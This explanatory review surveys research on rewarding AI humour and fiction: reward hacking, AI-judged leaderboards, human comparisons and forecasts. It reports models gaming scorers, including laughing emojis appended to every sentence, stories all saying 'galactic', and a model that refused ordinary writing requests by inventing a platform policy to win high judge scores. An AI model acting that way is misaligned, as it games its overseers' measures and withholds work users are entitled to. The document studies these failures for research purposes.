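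Learning individual preferences takes many votes, because votes are noisy and each listener's preferences must be learned separately. A reward model can need fewer votes per listener if it also learns from similar people, but then it partly averages their tastes again. Training a separate reward for each group also makes noise a bigger problem, because each reward learns from fewer votes.

New users are the hardest case because they haven't voted on anything. For them, a model would have to start with what most people like, such as wordplay of moderate length, and try something riskier after seeing their reactions.

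## Whether models improve or exploit the scorer

Training on almost any of these rewards will raise the score, but views on creative rewards differ on whether the writing also gets better. If people can build usable rewards for creative work, a model's jokes should become funnier as its score rises. Otherwise, the score should still rise, but readers should notice little improvement or even prefer the older version.

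*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an AI judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

If a judge favours long stories, a model can raise its score by writing better or by writing more, and writing more is easier. Reward hacking means that the part of the score that comes from the judge's bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Improvement and reward hacking can both occur in one training run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the score keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. A reward that appears to work in a short run may therefore appear to fail in a longer one.

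### A reward for making a partner laugh

Sam Larson tested two rewards for humour in conversation in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, a single-author preprint with no human ratings. Two language models chat about an office task, such as sorting a supply cupboard or debugging a spreadsheet. One, the partner, sometimes teases, complains or makes a joke. The other, the model in training, is told to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and its instructions don't mention being funny.

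The first reward was meant to measure surprise that still makes sense. A model predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, and a program used embeddings to compare both with the real one. A reply passed if it was far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist. The test couldn't distinguish witty replies from scrambled ones. When Larson shuffled the words of real replies, 13 of 50 shuffled replies passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones.

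A second check, which measured the probability a chat model assigned to the text, perfectly separated the shuffled replies from the real ones. But the combined test also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so Larson didn't use it for training.

The other reward came from an audience model, GLM-4.5-Air, which continued the conversation as the partner. The reward rose with the probability that the model's next message would begin with laughter. Larson measured this probability on a natural logarithm scale in nats, where one extra nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

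Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the predicted log-probability of laughter by an average of 6.36 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 580. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats, a factor of about 310. Neither addition improved the joke, though people may also laugh more when someone else is laughing.

To get a humour score, a formula converts the log-probability of laughter, L, to a scale from 0 to 1:

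humour score = (L + 18.4) ÷ 18.4, or 0 if this is negative

A reply scores 0 if the chance of a laugh is about one in 100 million and 1 if a laugh is certain. "Haha!" raises the score by 0.35 (6.36 ÷ 18.4).

### Fixes that left gaps

Larson first removed laughter from the trained model's replies before the audience model saw them, but the partner's laughter still affected the score. Once the partner had laughed, the audience model was more likely to predict another laugh, whatever the trained model wrote. This added about 0.10 to the humour score of the trained model's next reply.

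Removing both speakers' laughter from the scoring copy fixed this and reduced the benefit of eight common forms of laughter, including "lol" and "hahaha", to almost nothing. But the filter missed three other emojis and the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats. "Nice!", which a laughter filter wouldn't catch, added 1.19 nats.

Larson ran these attacks as tests, and the trained model didn't discover them. In roughly 150,000 replies, the most frequent of the four unblocked symbols appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies.

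### Three runs with little extra humour

Larson trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in three successive runs. The reward combined the humour score with staying on topic, avoiding repetition and avoiding certain formatting faults. The second run doubled the weight on humour from 30% to 60%. The third used the revised laughter filter and let training adjust more of the model. To evaluate the results, Larson used a different formula:

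combined score = share of replies on topic × (1 − repetition) × (1 + humour ÷ 2) × format check

The format check is 1 if every reply passes and 0 otherwise, so one fault gives the whole conversation a score of zero. The table compares the trained model with the original. The last two rows repeat the third test on new conversations.

| Test | Combined score | Humour score |
|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | +0.0593 | Almost no change |
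| After run 2 | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| After run 3 | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |
| First repeat | +0.0951 | +0.0148 |
| Second repeat | +0.1092 | +0.0086 |

The target for humour, set in advance, was +0.015. Every test missed it, one by only 0.0002. A gain of 0.0092 is about 0.17 nats, which makes a laugh roughly 18% more likely. Under the unprotected scorer, adding "Haha!" to every reply would have raised the score nearly 40 times as much.

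Humour enters the combined score at half weight, so it can explain only about 0.005 of the 0.0903 gain. Most of the rest came from a drop in conversations scoring zero, from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The other conversations averaged about 0.8, so this drop adds about 0.06. The model got better at avoiding faults, which may make it a better conversational partner but is a different skill from comedy.

The runs illustrate how a reward with several parts can rise while the part a developer cares about barely moves. They used one family of models and one audience model, so they don't establish that reinforcement learning can't teach conversational humour. Larson also tried a scorer trained on New Yorker caption votes, but its rankings tended to be the opposite of the audience model's, and it wasn't used for training.

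### A model that found the emoji

In an informal project, a developer's model learned on its own to use the laughing emoji. The developer had fine-tuned Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 48,000 examples from sources such as Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and university humour magazines. The developer then used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring each response against seven rubrics. The rubrics covered properties that are easier to check than whether a joke is funny, such as whether it named specific people and stuck to one premise.

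After a few hundred steps, the model was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji, because this raised its scores. The developer added an eighth rubric that gave an automatic zero for signs of laughter, hedging, comments about the response itself and phrases typical of AI.

Human votes had the same weakness. The developer also tried training on likes for TikTok comments, but some of the most popular comments, with around 50,000 likes, were rows of laughing emojis. These may be good responses to a funny video, but they don't show a model how to write a joke. Another attempt used pairs of "funny" and "unfunny" texts written by GPT-4o-mini. The funny versions were long and manic, while the unfunny ones were often closer to real deadpan. The developer was happier with the rubrics but published only samples, without ratings.

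An informal 2025 experiment, which Larson cites as a precedent, used GPT-4.1 to score jokes by Qwen3-8B. When GPT-4.1 scored only how funny each joke was, Qwen repeated classic jokes. When the rubric also rewarded originality, Qwen wrote absurd jokes with extra "bonus jokes" at the end. The third prompt was for a humour score that took originality into account, and the winning jokes included some about the devil swindling people. The rewards rose, but the experimenter didn't find the winning jokes funny.

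One reader asked Claude to rate the top joke and got 6 out of 10. When the same reader told Claude that it would be judging many jokes, some of them bad, and should be completely honest, the score fell to 3. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7. These are anecdotes, but a scorer that can be this sensitive to its instructions is an unreliable reward.

### Which shortcut a model finds first

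Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a possible explanation for why the Kimi model found the emoji and Larson's model didn't. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model already produces it sometimes and the judge rewards it. They call the combination exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share using the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

For example, if a model writes 256 answers per step, 1% of them use a trick, and the judge accepts the trick 75% of the time, the exposure is 1.92 rewarded tricks per step. In the study's main experiments, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

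In the experiments, an AI judge checked a model's answers to mathematics problems. Tricks for fooling the judge included submitting only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never used these tricks on its own, so the team added them to its training examples. Models exploited a trick in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first trick they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

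At 15 uses per 16,000 replies, Larson's most common unblocked emoji would appear only about 0.24 times in 256 replies. The Kimi model had trained on social-media posts, so it probably used laughing emojis fairly often from the start. Nobody has tested this explanation on comedy, but it suggests that developers should check which tricks a model already uses before training it.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the model exploited the scorer only on problems it usually got wrong. On those problems, a trick that the scorer accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems. Requests for jokes may be similarly vulnerable if a model rarely writes a funny one.

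### Stories that all became galactic

Exploitation is much clearer in a study of fiction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model using LitBench's reward model. People had only slightly favoured that reward model's choices among machine-written stories. The researchers tested the results with EQ-Bench, in which another AI judge scores 96 stories on 22 criteria.

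| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | EQ-Bench after 200 steps | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the reward model was the only training signal, the score it gave kept rising while the EQ-Bench score peaked and then fell. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Writing for one audience also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never received. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%.

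The second version added penalties during training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories, looked for bad habits in those with above-average rewards, and wrote a description of any new habit it found. A smaller model then checked every story for the listed habits and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one present. The 15 habits included sentimental epilogues, plots that grew to a cosmic scale and villains who changed their minds at once. The system dropped a penalty when the habit disappeared.

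GLM 5.2 also scored the EQ-Bench stories, so the penalised model may have done better partly because it had learned to avoid what GLM dislikes. The team used two other judges to check its results on a separate counselling task but reports no such check for fiction. The repetition is better evidence of reward hacking, since counting the word "galactic" doesn't require a judge.

### A refusal that won a writing test

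Using a second AI judge to check the first can fail badly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for a perfect judge. They trained smaller judges to copy its scores, trained writing models with the smaller judges' scores, and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

Most writing models trained with small judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned the maximum of 9 from those judges, while the large judge's scores fell. The best of these small judges had agreed closely with the large judge on ordinary answers, at about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, but that agreement didn't last once a model was training against it.

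When small judges reasoned before scoring, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to earn high scores by refusing requests. The large judge's scores rose too, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. When asked for at least 350 words on habits for success, the model claimed that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then marked the end of its response, praised its own refusal and invented a policy that banned this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

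The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the stronger Gemini 2.5. Warning the large judge about the trick didn't help. Newer judges may detect this trick, but a rising score from a second AI judge isn't enough to show that writing has improved.

The same weakness can affect rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run in which AI judges using a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

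### When people agree that the writing improved

Human readers have confirmed some gains. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained small models to write greetings. Compared with imitation alone, adding a reward model and reinforcement learning raised two automatic measures by 11.5% and 6.3%, and the human evaluation by 5.8%. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), on very long texts, an AI judge preferred the trained model to each rival in at least 62% of comparisons. Three people also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, though they declared more ties than the AI judge did.

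*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports both AI and human preferences for a wider range of open-ended tasks. A majority of AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. A majority of human raters, who weren't experts, preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. The human raters had a clear preference less often, but they also favoured the trained model overall.

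The 70.5% human win rate for Motwani and colleagues' stories is stronger evidence for fiction, because professional annotators made the comparisons. Their method also kept improving the stories' scores on an AI-judged test for more than 1,000 training steps, whereas a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred. Constructed rewards can therefore improve stories, at least for a while and from a weak starting point.

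The evidence for comedy is much worse. Lange's readers didn't prefer captions from the model trained on rewards, and Ajayi and Mitra found no gain from their version of reinforcement learning. Larson's humour score hardly rose even when the audience model was the judge. Tikhonov and Ivanov won their contest with the help of a learned scorer, but they used it only to select jokes, not to train a model to write them.

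### How well the defences work

Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. If one of three judges gives an extra two points for emojis, the average rises by only 0.67, but if all three do, it rises by the full two points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that reward models with different initial training work better together than ones that differ only in later fine-tuning, but that they all share some failures. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that current reward models often favour AI-written stories over human ones, which is likely one of these shared failures.

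Fresh human labels address the problem more directly, because people can judge the kind of text the model is writing now. For example, a reader who has seen ten galactic stories can vote against another. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that some newer methods retrain the reward model repeatedly for this reason. The main drawback is that every round requires more votes.

Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs, each including one reply with a known bad habit. The writing model then learned new habits that exploited the retrained reward model. The team had used the old reward model and the AI-written penalties to pick the winner of each pair, and they retrained the reward model only once. The result is evidence against patching a reward model with a list of known faults, but the experiment didn't test repeated retraining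 on new human choices.

Early stopping means keeping a copy of the model from before quality started to fall. In the fiction run without penalties, this would have prevented a loss of about four EQ-Bench points. But the developer needs a reliable outside measure to know when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a developer could not have detected the invented policies this way, because the stronger judge's scores were rising too.

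A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much training can change it, for better or worse. The penalty didn't prevent reward hacking in that study, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave some of a model's potential unused. Lange found a similar trade-off when changing the size of the updates.

Changing the target during training has had better results. Motwani's team added new criteria over time, and Baldo's added penalties as bad habits appeared. *Rubric Dropout* takes a simpler approach, randomly leaving out some criteria at every step, according to *RubricArmor* (2026). All three still depend on AI judges, so they can't correct a fault that the judges don't notice. The check that caught nonsense in Larson's shuffled replies also rejected some of the wit, so developers need to test whether a defence preserves good writing.

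### An experiment that could settle it

To tell improvement from exploitation, a developer could train a model on a humour reward and save six copies at regular intervals. Each copy and the original model would write jokes for new prompts. People whose votes didn't train the reward would then compare each copy's jokes with the original's, without knowing which model wrote which. Some of them should read twenty jokes in a row from each model, so that they can notice repetition.

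Suppose people prefer the best copy's jokes 60% of the time and a later copy's only 55%. By the same two-standard-error rule, detecting this drop takes about 780 votes per copy, or 4,680 for all six. At ten seconds a vote, that is 13 hours. The same test on pairs of 1,000-word stories would take about 620 hours, so comedy is the more practical place to start.

The developer should repeat the training with fresh human labels, with several judges and with changing penalties, and run each version more than once. The developer could also use the same scorer to pick the best of many jokes from the original model. If people like those jokes but not the trained model's, the scorer works for choosing jokes but fails as a training reward.

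If human preference rises with the reward throughout training, that would be strong evidence that people can build a usable reward for comedy. If human preference rises and then falls, the reward would be useful only for a limited time. If the reward rises from the start but people notice no improvement, even with fresh labels, Wei's explanation would look much stronger.

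## How people rate AI humour and fiction now

Even people at the same laboratory disagree about how large the gap is between AI and human writers. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, recalled in a *New York Magazine* interview that colleagues had told him they had a version of Claude that had "solved" humour, which he thought it clearly hadn't (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*).

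To measure the gap between models and human writers, researchers need to show people a model's work beside a person's without revealing which is which. Several recent humour studies include no human writers, so they can rank models but can't measure how far any model is from a good comedian.

### Thirty-seven teams and one simple prompt

SemEval's 2026 humour contest is the main recent test in which people voted on machine-written jokes. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 309 people registered and 37 teams submitted systems. The systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for GIFs. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system won in two languages.

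The contest organisers required some jokes to contain rare combinations of words, to make it hard to copy old jokes from the web, according to their announcement, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025). Anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid raters through the recruitment site Prolific, according to the MWAHAHA results page. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, reminded members of competing teams that they were not allowed to vote.

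Many of the entries were elaborate. In *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, for example, Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026) prompted a model with jokes in the styles of different comedians, then had a smaller model, trained on synthetic ratings, assess the results. Other teams used reinforcement learning, personas or theories of humour. The organisers' own baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest, and most of the elaborate systems that scored higher did so only slightly.

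Two systems can tie even if one is funnier, because a tie means only that the votes can't separate them. Tikhonov and Ivanov report a rating of 1041 for their English entry, with a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry formula in units where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the average entry was rated 1000, as is usual on such leaderboards, theirs would have won about 56% of its contests against average entries. The number of votes can be roughly estimated from the width of the interval. For closely matched systems, a 95% interval is about 1,360 ÷ √n points wide after n votes, so a width of 55 points fits roughly 600 votes on the English jokes. The Chinese interval, from 1031 to 1127, fits only about 200. Those votes were spread over many opponents, so a real but modest difference between two particular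 systems could easily have gone undetected.

The result weakens the case for selecting jokes with a learned preference model, since the contest's most successful system that used one only tied for first place with a plain prompt. The contest didn't measure how AI jokes compare with human ones, because programs generated every entry.

### A comedian that admits to being a machine

A better prompt made a larger difference in a study of AI stand-up. In *Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 32 people each watched two AI comedy acts online, in random order. Each act lasted seven to twelve minutes. Both used the same small OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini, and the same interface. The jokes appeared line by line with a synthetic voice, and viewers could press buttons to laugh or applaud.

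The baseline act came from a two-sentence prompt that asked for a talk-show script with jokes. For the other act, the researchers interviewed people with experience of comedy, studied videos of stand-up, and wrote detailed prompts that told the model to joke about being a machine. In one line, the machine comedian says it has read every dad joke ever written and is therefore "fluent in disappointment". The baseline act included a familiar story about going to the shops for milk, eggs and bread and coming home with 37 other things.

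Viewers rated the machine comedian's humour 4.89 on average and the baseline's 3.72. The difference is substantial, at about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 after correction for testing several qualities). Nearly half the participants criticised the baseline for imitating a human or relying on old jokes. Participants also tired of some of the machine comedian's material, especially its repeated complaints about how people treat it.

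Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the machine identity, but the successful prompt also included comedy techniques and far more guidance. A detailed prompt for an ordinary human-style act might have done just as well. Novelty may have helped too. One viewer found the act lively because "people seldom see machines talk about themselves", and that advantage would shrink if every chatbot did it.

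Both acts in the study were AI, and the participants' comments make clear that they knew this. The study therefore doesn't compare AI with human comedians, although its title could suggest otherwise. A rating of 4.89 could be well below what the same viewers would have given an amateur at an open-mic night. The participants were all between 19 and 31, and only two had ever performed stand-up.

### What an AI-judged leaderboard can establish

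Human votes are slow to collect, so some researchers rank models with AI judges instead. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes for 700 prompts. They took 300 prompts from the SemEval contest and added 400 of their own, including everyday situations, abstract concepts and quotations. Meta's Llama 3.3 then compared every pair of jokes for each prompt, making 25,200 comparisons in total. For each pair, it had to pick a winner and name the humour mechanisms, such as incongruity or wordplay.

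| Model | Wins, SemEval prompts | Wins, Ajayi and Mitra's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 51.3% |
| HumorGen-7B | 59.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5% | 5.9% |

The ranking changed little when Ajayi and Mitra repeated all the comparisons with a Qwen judge, which agreed with Llama on 82.9% of them. On each set of prompts, the two judges put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the same order. Llama also ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

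But two judges can agree because they share a bias. To check for this, Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models wrote them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.42 among the three people, 0.43 with Llama added to the group, and 0.51 between the two AI judges. Llama therefore agreed with these people about as well as they agreed with one another, a better result than in the same team's earlier test. The people still disagreed often, and three raters can't represent every audience.

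HumorGen-7B's high ranking should be treated with more caution because Ajayi and Mitra trained it on jokes picked by Llama 3.3, which was also the main judge. This is less worrying because the Qwen judge ranked it similarly, but human votes would better test whether a 7-billion-parameter model is funnier than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI judges may also exaggerate differences that people barely notice. In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, Agrawal and Mamidi had five Qwen3 models, with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes (in Miller, Amir and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*). An AI judge ranked the models in exact order of size, but human raters found no significant overall difference. On the themes where the raters agreed, they preferred the largest model, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.039). The AI judge was also influenced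 much more than people were by a joke's length and by the order in which it read the two jokes being compared.

HumorRank may have the same problem. On the SemEval prompts, its ratings imply that GPT-5's joke would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 75% of the time. But in the contest, human voters showed almost no preference between the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and a system that chose among jokes by GPT-5 and two Claude models. The jokes and prompts were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but an AI judge's win rate is a poor guide to how much funnier an audience would find a model's jokes.

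This leaderboard can't measure the gap between the models and people, even with a perfect judge, because no person took part. The ratings are relative, so the table could look the same if all nine models became twice as funny, or if none of them had ever written a good joke.

### Machine jokes beside human ones

*The Roast of GPT4o*, by Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, makes a comparison that the contest and the leaderboard lack. In this study, another paper in the volume edited by Miller and colleagues, participants rated snippets of insults written by GPT-4o and snippets from televised Comedy Central roasts, in which comedians mock a celebrity guest. They weren't told which were which. The human and AI insults got similar ratings, with no significant difference, and participants were not good at guessing the source, even though GPT-4o kept reusing certain phrases.

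This is a good result for a model released in 2024, but a test can miss a real difference. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 55% preference takes about 400 votes. Short written snippets also remove much of what a comedian does on stage. In the same volume, Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues analysed 90 filmed stand-up specials and found that audiences laughed more during topics on which the performers moved less (a correlation of −0.75 across 24 topics). They think comedians may go still before a punchline. A transcript doesn't record movement, so the test compared GPT-4o with human writing, not with comedy as audiences normally see it.

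Results for internet memes were more mixed. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* describes a study in which people, an AI model and human-AI teams captioned well-known images. The AI's memes had the highest average ratings, but people made the funniest individual ones. In *Who is Funnier, Humans or AI?*, Abdullahi points out that the human participants had little time and that crowdsourced raters may favour mainstream humour.

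Models have done worse against the best human cartoon captions. *Humor in AI* found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote less funny captions than the top human entrants in the New Yorker contest, though both models are now old. Readers in Lange's study also preferred human captions, but the model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the study can't show how a leading model would do.

Professional comedians disagree about jokes too. Amir, Ngo and colleagues, also in the workshop volume, asked three of them to rate the originality of 480 jokes, including 200 each by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. A formula based on how unusual each joke's ideas were had a correlation of 0.40 with the comedians' ratings. The comedians' disagreement limits how much of the variance in ratings any formula could predict, and the researchers calculate that this one predicted 82% of that amount. On that basis, even a perfect formula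 could reach a correlation of only about 0.44.

### The survivors of many attempts

The way researchers chose the jokes also favours humans in most of these comparisons. A published human joke has usually been filtered many times by its writer and by an editor or audience, while a model's joke is often its first attempt. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that comparing the two can bias a study against the model.

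The size of this bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose people and a model are equally funny, so that every attempt by either has the same chance of being the best. If a perfect judge picks the best of n human jokes and the best of m model jokes, the chance that the human joke is funnier is

P(human joke wins) = n ÷ (n + m)

| Human attempts | Model attempts | Human joke wins |
|---|---|---|
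| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 99.98% |
| 6,000 | 50 | 99.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |

The New Yorker data described earlier has roughly 6,000 captions per contest, so a winning caption could beat a model's single attempt almost every time even if the model were exactly as funny as the average entrant. Judges make mistakes, so the winner's advantage would be smaller in practice, but it could still be large.

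Lange's human captions came from the top 10% of entries. If the model's captions had matched the full range of human entries in quality, perfect readers would have ranked the human caption first about 90% of the time. Real readers did so 66.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was worse than successful entrants, but it doesn't establish that it was worse than ordinary entrants.

A fair test gives the AI and the human the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them. The right number depends on the question. To test whether a chatbot is good company, someone could compare its first reply with a friend's first reply. To test whether it could replace a comedy writer, an employer should let both write a hundred jokes and submit their best. The result also depends partly on the taste of whoever picks the model's best joke if a person does the picking, whereas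 a model that picks its own has to recognise a good joke as well as write one.

These two questions can have different answers, as the meme study found. Suppose human memes have an average rating of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, while a model's have an average of 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The model's typical meme is better, but if the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of a hundred human memes should get about 7.5 and the best of a hundred by the model about 7.1. The loss of variety during post-training could therefore keep models from writing the funniest jokes even after their average joke has caught up.

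### Prose by trained writers

A large study of fiction avoided much of this problem by commissioning new human work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both the writers and the models were asked to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of at most 450 words. Then 159 readers, some with the same kind of training as the writers and the rest members of the public, compared passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

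At first, the models worked only from prompts with instructions and examples. The expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the public's preferences were mixed. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, below 1 means readers preferred the human writers, and above 1 means they preferred the AI.

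| Expert readers' judgement | Prompted models | ChatGPT tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The tuned model's advantage was much larger for style than for quality, as expected, since it had trained on everything the author had written and human writers are rarely tested on imitating someone else's voice. The AI also did better on quality, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

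This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text and doesn't reward good writing. The model must therefore already have been able to write a convincing literary passage, or have been close enough that training on one author's books was sufficient. The researchers attribute the reversal largely to the loss of habits typical of AI prose, such as frequent clichés. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the tuned ones. These results support Lambert's complaint that chatbots' dull style comes more from post-training than from a lack of ability. They are harder to explain if a missing reward is the main obstacle.

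As with New Yorker captions, a developer building a reward would have to choose which readers to please. A reward model trained on the public's votes would do little to remove clichés that only experts dislike. The same language model could therefore seem nearly as good as a trained writer or much worse, depending on who reads its work.

A 450-word passage is long enough to judge sentences and voice, but too short to judge whether a writer can develop a character or prepare an ending. In Gurung and Lapata's early tests, readers almost always preferred the published chapters, but the models were much smaller, and the published chapters had been revised and edited, so the selection problem applies there too. A fair test of longer fiction would have trained writers and a leading model write complete stories from the same brief, with the same chance to revise, and ask readers to finish both.

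## What the gap implies for AI progress

Ratings of today's models cannot show whether the gap between mathematics and creative writing will last. People who expect models to keep improving at tasks with checkable answers disagree about what will happen with other tasks.

In his essay on verifier's law, Wei predicts a lasting "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. He thinks that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five of his conditions, but he makes no such prediction for other problems.

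Others expect practice on mathematics and code to teach general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that also improve a model's stories. A third forecast is that people will find ways to check what now seems uncheckable. Jia and colleagues, for example, hope to combine exact rules, comparisons with reference answers and AI judges of creative work in a single training approach.

| Forecast | Training only on checkable tasks | Adding rewards built for fiction |
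|---|---|---|
| Lasting unevenness | Fiction barely improves | Fiction improves briefly, then the model exploits the reward |
| Carry-over | Fiction improves too, perhaps more slowly | Little extra benefit |
| Conversion | Fiction barely improves | Fiction improves for as long as people can improve the rewards |

The forecasts can each be right about different skills. A model might learn to keep a plot consistent by training on mathematics and still need readers' votes to learn which endings people like.

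### Amodei's remaining doubt

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He uses the phrase to mean a huge number of AI systems working at the level of top experts. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

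Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggested Amodei doubted that the models could generalise, since people get good at both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Amodei replied that he already saw "substantial generalization" from one kind to the other, which was why he was almost sure. He expected that if he turned out to be wrong, many uncheckable skills would have improved, but not all.

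Amodei's main argument was an analogy with earlier language models. GPT-1, which he recalled training on fan fiction, did poorly at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

The GPT-2 analogy gives limited support to the idea that gains from analytical training will carry over to fiction, because GPT-2 got better at many kinds of text after training on many kinds of text. The closest parallel would be reinforcement learning that includes fiction, which would require a reward for fiction. Amodei also gave no measurements of the generalisation he described, and the company he runs benefits from confidence in its models.

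### New results with a checker

Creative work has to be new, so another possible explanation for the gap is that models are bad at novelty. Karpathy hinted at this in his 2025 interview with Patel when he said AI agents weren't very good at going beyond the kinds of material found on the internet. If that were the main obstacle, models should also struggle to find anything new in mathematics.

Wei's best example of AI progress on easily checked problems is AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. In one problem, it searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can confirm that the pieces fit and measure the outer hexagon, so even a tiny improvement earns a better score. Wei points out that such a system may learn to solve only one problem, which would normally be a serious fault but doesn't matter if nobody had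 solved that problem before. A comedian who needs one excellent joke could use the same approach if a program could score jokes.

OpenAI's recent results are much broader. In August 2026 it announced ten results on problems that had each been open for at least a decade, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a type of algebraic object. OpenAI published the results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

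On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one solved problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. A low success rate matters little when a computer can pick out the successes, but someone has to read every joke to find the funny ones.

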